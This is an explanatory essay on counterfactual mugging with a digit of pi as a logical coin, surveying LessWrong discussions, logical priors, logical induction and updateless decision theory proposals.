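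A mathematical fact used in place of a coin toss is called a logical coin. The digits of pi follow from its definition, so the 10,000th has to be 8. But five of the ten digits are odd, so someone who hadn't calculated the 10,000th would give a probability of one half to its being odd. This person has logical uncertainty, which means they haven't worked out a fact that follows from what they know. Before they do the calculation, being a payer is worth $4,950 to them, just as it was before the coin toss.

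Nesov challenged the intuition that a coin could have landed either way but a logical truth couldn't have been different. The coin in his first story was deterministic, so it couldn't have landed heads either. According to a later LessWrong writer, the remaining difference is that before the toss you lack information, and two consistent descriptions of the world fit what you know, whereas before the calculation you lack only computing power, and one of the two descriptions contains a contradiction you haven't found yet. The two kinds of ignorance can feel the same. One commenter imagined a fact about the world locked in a safe that you can open as soon as you solve a certain mathematical problem.

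Nesov didn't say in the post whether you should pay. When a reader asked, he answered that the case was essentially the same as the original. He leaned towards paying in both, though he had changed his mind a couple of times. But the cases are the same only if the predictor can make the same kind of prediction in both. When the digit is odd, it has to work out what you would have done if the digit had been even, that is, if a false statement of arithmetic had been true.

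### Replacing a result inside the program

Nesov explains the forecast with the next digit, the 10,001st, which is 5. You are now on the winning side, and the predictor has to decide whether to give you the $10,000. Suppose you are a computer program that decides whether to pay like this:

```
if is_odd(pi(10001)):
    give(100)
```

Here `pi` calculates a digit of pi, and `is_odd` checks whether it is odd. The program pays only when the digit is odd, and nobody asks for payment in that case. If the digit were odd and the predictor simply ran the program, it would see a payment and award the prize. An honest program, which pays only when the digit is even, would keep the money in the same test and win nothing. Before anyone had calculated the digit, the dishonest program would be worth $5,000 on average and the honest one −$50.

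Nesov was replying to someone who had recommended a plan like the dishonest one. This person argued that if you can calculate the digit later, you should refuse whenever it is even, and that if it is odd, the predictor's simulation of you will calculate that too and will pay.

Nesov answers that the predictor must not ask what you do in reality. It has to find the parity check in your program, remove it, and write in the result that an even digit would have given. The altered program is:

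```
if False:
    give(100)
```

This program never pays, so the predictor gives you nothing. If the predictor alters the honest payer's program in the same way, the altered program pays and the payer wins $10,000.

Nesov thinks we do something similar whenever we ask what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way. We take an agent that knows the coin landed heads and replace that knowledge with "tails". This is easy because the result of a toss enters the agent's mind from outside, as a single value. But the agent works out the parity of a digit itself, and the calculation might be scattered through code that nobody could read. Nesov's solution is to look at what the question means. If you understand what the predictor is asking about the 10,001st digit, something in you represents that digit, and the predictor has to change that representation.

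One reader tried to break the method with a program that pays if it can prove a contradiction. Nesov replied that the predictor introduces no contradictions because it replaces the calculation of pi with a number, rather than making the calculation give a wrong answer. The result is an ordinary program that anyone can run.

That is a good reply, but it doesn't specify how much the predictor should delete. A cautious program might calculate the digit by two different formulas and stop if the results disagree. If the predictor replaces only one result, the program stops, and the predictor learns nothing about whether it would pay. So the predictor has to find every way the program could discover the truth.

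Another reader asked what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. Someone who learned long multiplication at school might answer 38, because 3 × 3 supplies the last digit. But a machine that works in binary can add 13 to 26 without multiplying 3 by 3, so it would still get 39. Nesov replied "Which 3*3?", because in his view the question makes sense only for a system that contains that fact in a particular place.

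Awkwardly, Nesov's method could lead the predictor to make different forecasts for two programs that always behave alike in reality, because the programs do their arithmetic differently. In the original game, two people who would give the same answer on hearing "tails" always get the same forecast.

### Choosing the position at random

Nesov also suggests treating the position of the digit as the random element. The predictor might have asked about the 10,000th digit or the 10,001st, and its choice acts as the coin toss. To forecast what you would do on an even digit, it runs your program with 10,000 in place of 10,001. The program calculates a real digit, 8, so nobody has to imagine that mathematics is different. The dishonest program finds an even digit, refuses to pay, and wins nothing.

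This version is clear because picking the position works like tossing an ordinary coin. As far as you knew, the position really could have been a different one, and pi only determines which result each position gives.

It also matters who chose the position in pi. One of Nesov's readers objected that the predictor could have known the digit beforehand and used it to take your money reliably. Nesov replied that, as in the original problem, the predictor's decision to play doesn't depend on the outcome. This is easy to believe when someone tosses a coin in front of you, but harder with pi, because anyone can look up a digit that makes you lose.

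Commenters on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a 2012 LessWrong post, discussed how a predictor could show that it hadn't cheated. One proposed that it toss a coin to decide whether to check for an odd digit or an even one. Another imagined a predictor that rewards you if the ten-billionth digit is 0, 2 or 5, and that chose those numbers because people have ten fingers. A third said he would assign the reward a probability of 0.3 if he could verify that this was the only reason for the choice.

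You don't need much assurance that the predictor picks digits fairly to prefer being a payer. Let *s* be the probability that it always picks a digit it knows to be even. Before you know the digit, being a payer is worth (1 − *s*) × $4,950 − *s* × $100, which is positive unless *s* is above about 98%.

### What if zero were odd?

Wei Dai asked Nesov whether he would still pay if the predictor replaced "the 10,000th decimal digit of pi" with "the 10,000th positive integer", or with "0". In the "0" version, the predictor would ask for $100 because 0 is even, and say that it would have given him $10,000 if 0 had been odd. If Nesov wouldn't pay, Dai wanted to know what is special about the digit of pi. If he would, Dai wanted to know how anyone could work out what he would do if 0 were odd.

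A payer can answer the first half by pointing out that someone who hadn't calculated the digit would have given odd a probability of one half. No adult ever thought that 0 had a 50% chance of being odd, so nobody would have accepted a bet on it. A participant in the 2012 discussion similarly argued that an agent would never have committed itself to paying on a logical coin as simple as "1 is not equal to 1", because it would already have known the answer. But this makes the right choice depend on how good you are at arithmetic. A laptop can calculate 10,000 digits of pi in a fraction of a second, so finding the 10,000th digit is not much harder for it than telling whether 0 is odd.

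The second half of Dai's question is harder. If you suppose that a false statement of arithmetic is true and keep the rest of arithmetic, you can prove anything. A commenter in another discussion of the logical coin supposed that 1 + 1 = 3. But each 1 equals 1 + 1 − 1, which is now 3 − 1, so 1 + 1 is also (3 − 1) + (3 − 1) = 4. The answer you get depends on the order in which you reason. The digit of pi leads to the same problem once you calculate it. If you suppose that the 10,000th digit is odd and then find that it is 8, you will conclude that 8 is odd.

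Dai came to think there is no objective answer to what you would do if the digit had the other parity. The predictor's answer is more or less arbitrary and depends on how someone programmed it. If you knew its program and the prize were large enough, you would rewrite your own code so that the predictor's method output "pays". Dai concluded that if a good decision rule has to handle such games, no rule is reflectively consistent, since every agent would want to change itself to suit some predictor.

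This is a problem for payers who rely on reflective consistency. They could exclude games in which the forecast depends on how an agent's code is arranged rather than on what the agent would do, just as Greene excludes demons who punish agents simply for following a particular theory. But that would also exclude Nesov's method, at least when it treats programs with the same behavior differently.

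Nesov accepted that some facts are much harder to replace than others. The 10,000th digit of pi is independent of most of what you know, so he thought it fairly easy to locate its influence on you. The fact that 1 is odd affects nearly everything, so replacing it would be difficult, and the right way to do it isn't intuitively obvious. He thought the difference was one of degree and trusted that the method would extend even to such cases.

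A rule from the 2012 discussion might explain the difference. Everything follows from a false premise, so when the digit is odd you can prove both "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses". Under the rule, the predictor should believe whichever statement has the shorter proof. If the agent is a straightforward payer, you can prove the first in a few lines by reading its program. The only way to prove the second is to calculate thousands of digits and show that the premise is false. The rule doesn't help much in the case of 0, because proving that 0 isn't odd takes almost no work, so both proofs are short.

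Dai's worry about arbitrariness applies here too. One participant asked why an agent should lose the prize just because a very short proof of the digit's parity happens to exist. The best answer offered was that a logical coin may count as a coin only if its result is harder to prove than simple facts about the agent. *How counterfactual are logical counterfactuals*, a LessWrong question about what would follow if π were 3, drew the response that essentially no aspect of reasoning with limited resources has a satisfactory theory yet.

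### Being told that the digit is even

Dai noticed that the problem becomes well defined with a small change, which is to ask what you would do if someone told you the digit was even. There may be no answer to what you would do if it were even. The predictor runs your program, gives it the message "the digit is even", and sees whether it pays. The program can receive this message even if it is false.

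The writer who distinguished lack of information from lack of computing power used the same idea to build a logical version of the game in which the predictor asks for money whether the digit is even or odd. You hear the digit's true parity, and you win $10,000 if you would have paid on hearing the opposite, so the payoffs are the same as with a coin.

Dai's change works if you can't calculate the digit yourself. The 2012 commenter who raised the issue thought that if you can, the problem is no longer well defined. It makes no sense to ask what you would have done after verifying that the digit was even, because verifying it would have shown you that it was odd.

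You can still ask what you would do on hearing the message, but it is no longer a dilemma if you can check the digit before deciding. If you always check and the message is true, you keep your $100. If the message is false, you must be inside the predictor's forecast, because the predictor is honest with real people, so you pay and the real you collects $10,000. Before the calculation, this plan is worth 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000, which is $50 more than always paying. Refusers can follow it too, if they care about the real person's money, since they pay only when paying causes the prize.

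The dilemma returns only if the predictor interferes with the check. The commenter considered asking what you would do if your calculation malfunctioned and gave the answer "even", but thought this would mean doubting your own mental faculties.

Dai had already suggested in 2009 that an agent should have that doubt. If the predictor makes its forecast by altering your program and running it, you can't be sure that you are the original program. When your parity check returns "even", the digit may be even, or it may be odd and the predictor has altered you to get "even" anyway. If you gave each parity a probability of one half before the check, and the predictor runs one altered copy when the digit is odd, the result doesn't change your probabilities, and paying is still worth $4,950. You can pay for this reason and still believe that a logical truth could never have been otherwise.

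Dai hadn't worked out the details of his suggestion, which resembles the argument that you might be the predictor's simulation. Like that argument, it gives you no reason to pay a predictor that only reasons about an altered program and never runs it. Nesov later said he would put the matter differently. In his view, an agent can know its own code perfectly without knowing what the code will do, so its uncertainty is about the code's behaviour. He added that he still had serious gaps in his understanding.

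### Editing what the agent believes

In a 2025 LessWrong exchange, one participant saw nothing confusing about the logical version. They suggested that the predictor could draw a causal graph of your mind, showing which of your beliefs and decisions depend on which others. It could then change your knowledge of the digit, along with everything that depends on it, and see whether you paid. The participant thought you should obviously pay such a predictor.

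A sceptic asked for an algorithm that turns any mind into a causal graph, and suggested trying it on a simple mind, such as the early language model GPT-2. There may be no simple or unique way to do this. If so, the right choice depends on exactly how the predictor works, and you might do best by tricking it or by changing yourself into something it can recognise.

The first participant agreed that the answer depended on what the predictor was doing, but hadn't tried to formalise this. As a rough approach, they suggested treating mathematical beliefs as something an FDT agent receives from outside, as if from a reference book. The predictor would then change one entry in the book. An agent that reads "odd" knows that it might be deciding what it would do in a world that doesn't exist, and pays if the bet was a good one. In the participant's example, the predictor looks up an extremely distant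 digit and asks for $1, but would have paid 10¹⁰⁰ dollars if the digit had been different. The two cases diverge when the predictor announces the digit, and the agent can learn from everything that happens before then.

This rule is clear for an agent that looks up its mathematics, but less clear for one that calculates, because the predictor has to decide how far the change should spread. The participant was willing to let it spread far, and imagined a predictor that edits your memories so that you recall pi as always having started with 3.15, or makes you believe that 2 + 2 = 3. But the more the predictor edits, the less reason we have to treat the result as a forecast of what you would do.

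Someone else in the exchange pointed out that FDT and UDT agents already suppose something impossible whenever they imagine choosing differently, because their program's output is itself a mathematical fact. This person thought that was safer than supposing a different digit. An agent normally can't prove what it will choose before it chooses, so imagining another choice doesn't contradict anything it has proved, but it may well have proved what the digit is. If that's right, someone could accept FDT's treatment of Newcomb's problem and still think that the digit of pi raises a new difficulty.

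### Carlsmith's predictor

In *Can you control the past?*, Carlsmith (2021) prevents the predictor from choosing a digit that suits it by having it commit to the game before it knows the X-th digit of pi. With odd and even swapped to match Nesov's version, the predictor will ask you for $1,000 if the digit is even. If the digit is odd, it will give you $1,000,000, provided it predicts that you would have paid on an even one. It then learns that the digit is even and asks for the money. These are the stakes Yudkowsky used, so being a payer was worth $499,500 before anyone knew the digit. Carlsmith doesn't specify how the predictor would work out what you would have done, so Dai's question about that remains open.

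He uses a digit to make it harder to justify paying out of concern for versions of yourself in other quantum branches or possible worlds. But he suspects that this justification may survive, depending on how the position X was chosen. If a random event picked X, the predictor may have looked up a different position in some other branches and found an odd digit, and in those branches a payer is a millionaire. You could try to rule this out by having the predictor use a position that nothing random had influenced.

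Carlsmith discusses the case as a conflict with MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, under which you should choose the option that brings you the most when you are certain what each would bring. Paying violates this principle whether the predictor uses a coin or a digit of pi. Carlsmith finds the principle attractive but doesn't think violating it is a decisive reason to refuse.

Carlsmith is more troubled by the payer's reliance on an earlier point of view, which you may never have had. When the coin is a digit of pi, your imagined earlier self must also be ignorant of some mathematics, and it is unclear how much. He asks whether this self knows basic facts about logic, and how likely it thinks it is to be born into a world where 2 + 2 = 5.

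If impossible worlds count, a payer has to weigh rivals who could never exist as well as possible ones such as No-mega, and nobody knows how much weight to give the impossible ones. Carlsmith writes that he basically doesn't know how this is supposed to work.

A payer could judge the deal from the viewpoint of an earlier self who understands arithmetic but hasn't calculated the digit. That self assigns a probability of one half to the digit being odd and zero to 2 + 2 = 5. This seems the most sensible viewpoint for the 10,000th digit, but the payer still has to choose it, and someone who calculates faster would have to imagine a different self.

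### Which versions are well posed?

If the predictor has to find out what you would have done had the digit really been even, the problem isn't well posed, because there is no agreed way to do this. Each of the more definite methods gives a usable answer. The table shows what three plans are worth under each method to someone who hasn't yet calculated the digit and thinks odd and even equally likely.

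| How the predictor makes its forecast when the digit is odd | Always pay when asked | Always refuse | Check the digit, and pay only if it is odd |
|---|---|---|---|
| It tells your program that the digit is even | $4,950 | $0 | $5,000 |
| It replaces every result of your check with "even" | $4,950 | $0 | $0 |
| It runs your program on a position whose digit is even | $4,950 | $0 | $0 |

The first method creates a real dilemma only for someone who can't check the digit. That person is in the same situation as someone facing Nesov's coin and has the same reasons to pay or refuse. The third method also creates a dilemma for someone who can check, but only because the digit's position takes the place of the coin toss.

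Replacing the results is the only method in the table that keeps the new feature of the logical version, which is that the person who pays may have proved for themselves that the prize was impossible. The problem is well posed only if it also specifies which parts of the program the predictor changes. People who disagree about whether to pay may be imagining different changes.

The card game from *Embedded Agency* doesn't require specifying any change. A commenter on the logical version suggested dealing Alice's card with a pseudorandom number generator, a program whose results look random but follow entirely from its starting number. If Alice gets a low card, a high one was mathematically impossible. But Bob can't predict the generator either, so he only has to ask which cards Alice would hide, without supposing anything false. As long as he knows her habits, her best policy is still to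 hide her card whether it is high or low.

Alice learns her card by looking at it, but an agent that calculates the digit of pi itself has to pay for the sake of a result it has proved false. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* discusses whether the agent should still give that result the probability it assigned before the calculation.

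## Can an agent ignore mathematics it has already worked out?

Suppose you are writing a program that will meet Nesov's predictor tomorrow. The predictor will use the parity of the millionth digit of pi in place of a coin toss. You can't calculate the digit, but your program will run on a much faster computer and can. Even and odd are equally likely as far as you know, so a program that pays has an expected value of $4,950, and you want to write one. Tomorrow, though, the program can prove that the digit is even. To the program, being asked for $100 because the digit is even is then like being asked for $100 because 2 + 2 = 4.

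*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* uses this conflict to argue that the program should pay. Your only decision is whether the program pays if asked. Making it pay means accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, and anyone who thinks the two equally likely should take that bet.

The same reasoning applies to an AI writing its own successor. If the AI would refuse to pay once it could calculate the digit, it would prefer a successor that pays, so it isn't reflectively consistent. To avoid this, it has to keep assigning a probability of one half to the digit being odd, however obvious the digit becomes. Mathematical probabilities that an agent keeps permanently are called a logical prior. An agent with a logical prior still cares about the world in which the digit is odd, even though arithmetic rules that world out, just as a UDT agent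 still cares about the heads world after the coin lands tails.

One commenter replied that calculating a digit differs from seeing a coin. A UDT agent starts with a fixed collection of possible worlds. When it sees tails, it learns only where it is in that collection, but when it calculates the digit, it learns that some of those worlds were never possible, which changes the value of every plan. The commenter didn't know how an agent should weigh its opinion of a plan before the calculation against its opinion afterwards, but thought it should probably refuse in this case.

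Another participant thought a logical prior was very likely the right answer to "what kind of AI should I write?" but found Wei Dai's question, which decision theory he should follow himself, much harder. Someone who refuses to pay can accept the logical prior as advice to programmers and still deny that it determines what they should do once they have calculated a digit.

### A bet the agent should calculate

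An agent that never revised its mathematical beliefs would do badly at almost everything else. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes that under any solution the agent should pay Nesov's predictor when the coin is replaced by a digit of pi, but should calculate the digit if someone offers it an ordinary bet.

Suppose the plain bet wins $12,000 if the digit is odd and loses $10,000 if it is even. An agent that can calculate the digit should do so and accept only if the digit is odd. The table compares the expected value of three rules before the calculation. In the mugging, the predictor forecasts what the agent would do if its calculation gave "even", whatever the digit actually is.

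| Rule | Plain bet | Mugging |
|---|---|---|
| Always act on your latest calculations | $6,000 | $0 |
| Always act as if odd and even were equally likely | $1,000 | $4,950 |
| Decide beforehand how to use the calculation in each game | $6,000 | $4,950 |

Whenever the predictor asks for money, an agent following the first rule finds that the digit is even, so it refuses and never wins the prize. An agent following the second rule accepts the plain bet, even if it has proved that it will lose $10,000. The third rule does well in both games, but it is hard to turn into an algorithm.

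Dai's UDT plans a response to everything the agent might observe, but the agent calculates the digit as part of its own reasoning instead of observing it. If the agent gives equal weight to odd and even and chooses only between "accept" and "refuse", it can't choose "accept if the digit turns out to be odd".

The workshop's participants first needed a way to reason sensibly about a false digit. They tried building a mathematical theory one statement at a time, checking only that no short proof led to a contradiction. This failed whenever a statement and its denial both led to a short contradiction. They then tried rating theories by how many consistency checks they passed, but this produced opposite conclusions from the same premise.

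Their third attempt worked better. The agent takes two copies of ordinary arithmetic and adds "the billionth digit of pi is even" to one and "the billionth digit of pi is odd" to the other. One copy is now contradictory, but only a very long proof would reveal the contradiction. The agent samples proofs about its own winnings at random, favoring short ones. A short proof in the first copy shows that a payer loses $100, and a short proof in the second shows that a payer wins $10,000. The agent weights the two copies equally, so it pays.

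To handle the plain bet as well, the agent uses Dai's idea of choosing which program to run next, instead of which answer to give. In the plain bet, it runs "calculate the digit, then accept if it is odd" because that program is worth $6,000. In the mugging, the same program would never pay when asked, so the agent runs one that simply pays.

The solution works only with a suitable logical prior, and someone still has to choose which false theories to include and how to weight them. It also works only for digits that are hard to calculate. If the agent included a theory in which the first digit of pi was even, it would quickly find a contradiction and could then give a short proof of any claim about its winnings.

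### Paperclips and staples

The workshop's problem was a variant of one that Dai posed in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012), which involves two agents with different goals. Suppose you care only about making paperclips and a rival cares only about making staples. A powerful being has created a universe and used the millionth digit of pi to decide which of you controls it. The possibilities are as follows, with odd and even swapped to match Nesov's game.

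| Digit | Who is in control | If they keep control | If they hand it over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | You | 10¹⁰ paperclips | 10²⁰ staples |
| Odd | Your rival | 10¹⁰ staples | 10²⁰ paperclips |

The being tells you that the digit is even, and your own calculation confirms it. Your rival then asks you for control of the universe, arguing that before either of you knew the digit, you would both have agreed that whoever got control would hand it over. That deal would have given you a one-half chance of 10²⁰ paperclips instead of a one-half chance of 10¹⁰.

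One reader first answered that you should keep everything. You and your rival both know the digit, so the deal can no longer bring you any paperclips, and your rival has nothing else to offer. Dai asked what the reader would do if they heard the rules before they could calculate the digit and could rewrite themselves. In that case, it seems right to become someone who hands over control. The reader changed their mind more than once and finally said they were confused. They were troubled that learning the digit seems to make things worse whatever the digit is, since the deal is attractive to both sides only while neither knows who would have to give something up.

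Dai's problem doesn't include a forecast, so you can state it without explaining how a predictor would work out what you would do if arithmetic were different. But a participant in the 2012 discussion pointed out that you need something similar to solve it, because judging whether the deal is fair requires knowing whether your rival would have handed over control if the digit had been odd.

Dai also gave a more practical example, in which two people are building an AI together and disagree about its goals. They could settle on a compromise now, while they don't know how powerful the AI will be or how efficiently it will pursue each goal. Or they could give it both sets of goals and have it work out a compromise later, when it knows more. A compromise made now will probably look wrong later, but by then one of them may have much less to gain from compromising.

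### Beliefs that improve with thinking

So far the agents have assigned a probability of one half to a digit they can't calculate. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks readers for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi. Most people would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10, although nobody has proved that the digits of pi are evenly spread. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this uncertainty, because if you are certain of the axioms of arithmetic, you must also be certain of everything that follows from them, including the digit.

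*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement of arithmetic and improves those probabilities over time. You can picture it as a market where computer programs trade shares in statements. A share in "the 10,000th digit of pi is odd" pays $1 if the statement is proved, and its price is the statement's probability. Before any trader has worked out the digit, the share costs about 50 cents. If the prices stayed wrong in a way that a trader could detect, that trader could keep making money forever. A logical inductor is an algorithm whose prices never allow this.

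Once the traders have calculated that the 10,000th digit is 8, a share that pays out if the digit is odd costs almost nothing. An agent that uses the latest prices therefore values paying Nesov's predictor at almost exactly −$100, and refuses. But the agent needs those same prices for the plain bet.

The agent may not be able to solve the problem by going back to its old prices. A UDT agent facing an ordinary coin can do something similar, because its prior already covers heads, tails and everything else it might see. A logical inductor has no such prior, and its early prices come from a market that has done very little computation, so they may be unreliable even on matters unrelated to pi.

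A universal inductor is an attempt to supply the missing prior. It is a logical inductor that starts without being told which mathematical theory is true. *A Failed Attempt at Updatelessness Using Universal Inductors* explains why this doesn't keep it unsure about distant digits of pi. A universal inductor favours patterns with short descriptions, and a sequence that follows pi all the way is much simpler to describe than one that follows pi for a long time and then changes. After seeing enough digits beginning 3.14159, a powerful universal inductor will therefore predict the distant digits correctly, whether or not it knows that it is dealing with arithmetic.

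### Averaging over many digits

In *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, the agent keeps its latest beliefs but imagines a long series of muggings, one for each digit of pi, instead of only the one it faces. It then follows the strategy with the highest average winnings.

The first ten decimal places of pi are 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, 3 and 5. Seven are odd and three are even, so a payer would win 7 × $10,000 − 3 × $100 = $69,700, or $6,970 a round. A refuser would win nothing. Over a very long series, the payer's average should be near $4,950 a round if odd and even digits are about equally common. The agent can know every digit and still see that paying is the better strategy.

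The agent cares only about the round it is in, unlike in the repeated game, where paying now can improve its later winnings. It uses the other rounds to find out which strategy is good. One commenter compared this with adding artificial uncertainty, and the reply was that it is like pretending not to know which round you are in.

Whether the agent pays depends on which series it imagines. If it considers only the positions where the digit is even, a payer loses $100 in every round, so the agent refuses, even though the predictor is still asking for $100 on the same digit. The choice of series therefore determines the answer, as the choice of prior does in UDT. Someone who refuses to pay can reasonably say that a person who knows the digit is even should compare themselves only with others in the same situation.

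The method has two further weaknesses. It assumes we already have a reliable way to work out what the agent would have won with another strategy. It also uses only long-run averages, so it can miss a single early decision whose effects last for ever.

### Letting an earlier self choose the policy

The agent in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses its early beliefs, expressed as rough prices, only to choose a policy. The policy is a program that receives the inductor's later, better prices and chooses an act.

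This meets the workshop's requirement. While the digit is still unknown, the policy that looks best for the plain bet is to accept if the later prices show that the digit is odd. For the mugging, the policy that looks best is to pay whatever the later prices show. The agent therefore uses its calculation in the plain bet and ignores it in the mugging. The post also reports that an agent using this method takes one box in Agent Simulates Predictor and refuses to pay in XOR blackmail.

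The method works only if the early self can't yet calculate the digit. The following table shows how an agent would respond to a request for $100 if its early self assigned a probability of one half to anything it couldn't calculate.

| What the early self can calculate | Third digit of pi | 10,000th digit | Trillionth digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing at all | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| What most people can do in their heads | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
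| What a laptop can do in a second | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
| Everything | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

Letting an earlier self set the policy makes the agent pay in more cases, but that self also knows less about everything else. An early self that can't calculate anything may think 2 + 2 = 5 quite likely, and commit the agent to sacrifices that benefit worlds where it is true. A later self avoids this mistake, but it also refuses in the cases where advocates of paying most want it to pay. The post treats this as a real trade-off and offers no principled way to choose how early the self should be.

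One commenter warned that an AI that ignores too much of what it has learned may hand over control to beings that we don't think exist, while an AI that ignores too little may miss out on cooperating with distant agents who reason in the same way. Another suggested having an even earlier self decide how to use the early self's beliefs, but then someone has to choose how early that self should be.

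The early self's choice is also final. A good policy might keep looking for better policies, but nothing guarantees that the early self will choose one like that. *Embedded Agency* raises the more general difficulty that following your earlier self's plan makes sense only if that self could foresee every situation you might face. A real agent has to think of new possibilities as it goes, so its earlier self doesn't know enough to make all its decisions.

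The method also seems to fail in a puzzle called Troll Bridge. Learning agents occasionally try a random policy. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses during one of these experiments, and otherwise lets it cross safely. The agent should cross whenever it isn't experimenting, but a rough proof suggests that it will eventually conclude that crossing is always bad and stay away except when it experiments. Choosing an earlier self only delays this, because even an early self that improves slowly will find the argument in the end.

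### What the agent can safely learn

Some researchers now doubt that an agent can, or should, ignore mathematics in full generality. One reason is that a logical inductor's knowledge of pi is spread across its traders. Some might calculate digits by a textbook formula, others by estimating them from random samples, and others by methods too obscure for anyone to recognise. A predictor that used Nesov's method of replacing results would probably miss some of them.

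If the predictor merely gives a program a false message about the digit, the program can check the digit and tell that it is inside a forecast. An inductor that still calculates the true digit can do the same, so it can pay in the forecast and refuse in reality. On this view, the puzzle is mainly about influencing the predictor's calculation, and solving it doesn't require caring about impossible worlds.

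The same reasoning suggests how the agent should treat the rest of mathematics. Suppose a predictor asks for $1 on tails, and on heads gives $2 to anyone who would have paid on tails. Before you choose a policy, you may look at a light that is equally likely to be green or red. The probability of heads is 75% if the light is green and 25% if it is red.

- If you don't look, always paying is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50.
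- If you look and see green, paying is worth 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25.
- If you look and see red, paying is worth 0.25 × $2 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.25, so you refuse and get nothing.

Looking is therefore worth 0.5 × $1.25 = $0.625 on average, which is better than $0.50. This holds only if the light stays the same colour when the predictor considers what you would have done had the coin landed the other way. If the predictor would change the light too, you should choose your policy before you look.

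An agent should learn everything that would stay the same in the predictor's forecast, then choose its policy. This rule is more definite than "ignore mathematics", and it explains why the agent needn't take 2 + 2 = 5 seriously when the predictor would leave 2 + 2 = 4 unchanged. To apply the rule to a digit of pi, though, the agent has to know which facts the predictor would change.

The dilemma can also arise with a predictor that never changes anything. Suppose nobody, including the predictor, can learn anything today about the parity of some distant digit, but everybody will be able to calculate it tomorrow. Today the predictor estimates the probability that the agent will pay $1 tomorrow if the digit is even. Tomorrow, if the digit is odd, it gives the agent $10 with that probability. If the digit is even, it asks the agent for $1. Before anyone knows the digit, an agent certain to pay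 can expect 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50, and an agent certain to refuse can expect nothing. Because the predictor makes its forecast while both answers still seem possible to it, it doesn't have to fake a calculation, and the agent can't outwit it by calculating secretly. An agent that calculates tomorrow that the digit is even still has to decide whether to pay, knowing that it could never have won the $10.

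### Thinking for as long as the question deserves

*UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* (2024) proposes a more definite way to limit the early self, which may think about a question only for a time proportional to the question's length. A trillion has 13 digits and a quadrillion has 16, so the early self gets only slightly longer to think about the quadrillionth digit of pi than about the trillionth. An agent following this rule pays when the predictor uses the trillionth digit. It refuses if the predictor uses the third digit, or asks for money because 206,892,346 is even, since it can work out those answers almost as soon as it hears the question.

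Under this rule, if the predictor described the billionth digit as "the 1 + 1 + 1 + …th" and took several months to finish, the agent would have months to calculate the digit and could refuse to pay. This is less strange than it sounds, because an agent has to spend at least as long on a question as it takes to understand it.

Ordinary logical inductors can't follow this rule. The price of one statement can depend on the prices of all the others, so the early market can't price a new statement in isolation. The proposed solution arranges statements like rooms in a hotel with infinitely many floors, with each statement on the floor that matches its length. Traders on a floor can see prices only on that floor and the ones below, and they carry any unspent money upwards. The price of a new statement then depends on a limited number of floors, so the agent can work out later what its early self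 would have believed. The author still ran into technical problems when trying to make the whole decision theory behave sensibly, and describes the proposal as unfinished.

A reader objected that the decision to pay should depend on whether you trust the predictor, not on how hard the calculation is. This may explain why the third digit seems suspicious, since everyone knows what it is. But people who accept Nesov's assurances about the predictor can still disagree about whether to pay.

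Another post in the series, *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* (2024), says an early self should leave a decision to its later self if it expects the later self's decision to turn out at least as well as anything it could choose now. This condition holds for the plain bet, because the later self will know the digit. It can fail if the other party can see what the early self commits to but can't work out what the later self will do. It also fails in Nesov's game, because the later self would refuse to pay and so lose the early self an average of $4,950.

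*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops an account of rational choice for agents that can't work out every mathematical fact and that face decisions repeatedly, including bets on digits of pi. It suits plain bets, where an agent can learn from its record. It is harder to apply to a predictor that asks only once, because someone has to decide which earlier cases were similar.

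The 2025 results by Demski and his two colleagues concern stable agents, which keep their own decision rule. According to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, the main theorem about updateless agents assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the agent knows every mathematical truth from the start. An omniscient agent would always have known that the 10,000th digit of pi is even. It would refuse to pay, and its earlier self would have agreed, so the theorem can't show whether an agent should ignore its own calculations. *Tiling Without Omniscience* tries to replace omniscience with a condition on the beliefs of an inductor. Even if that succeeds, whether the agent pays on a digit of pi will depend on how much its inductor had worked out when the agent chose its policy.
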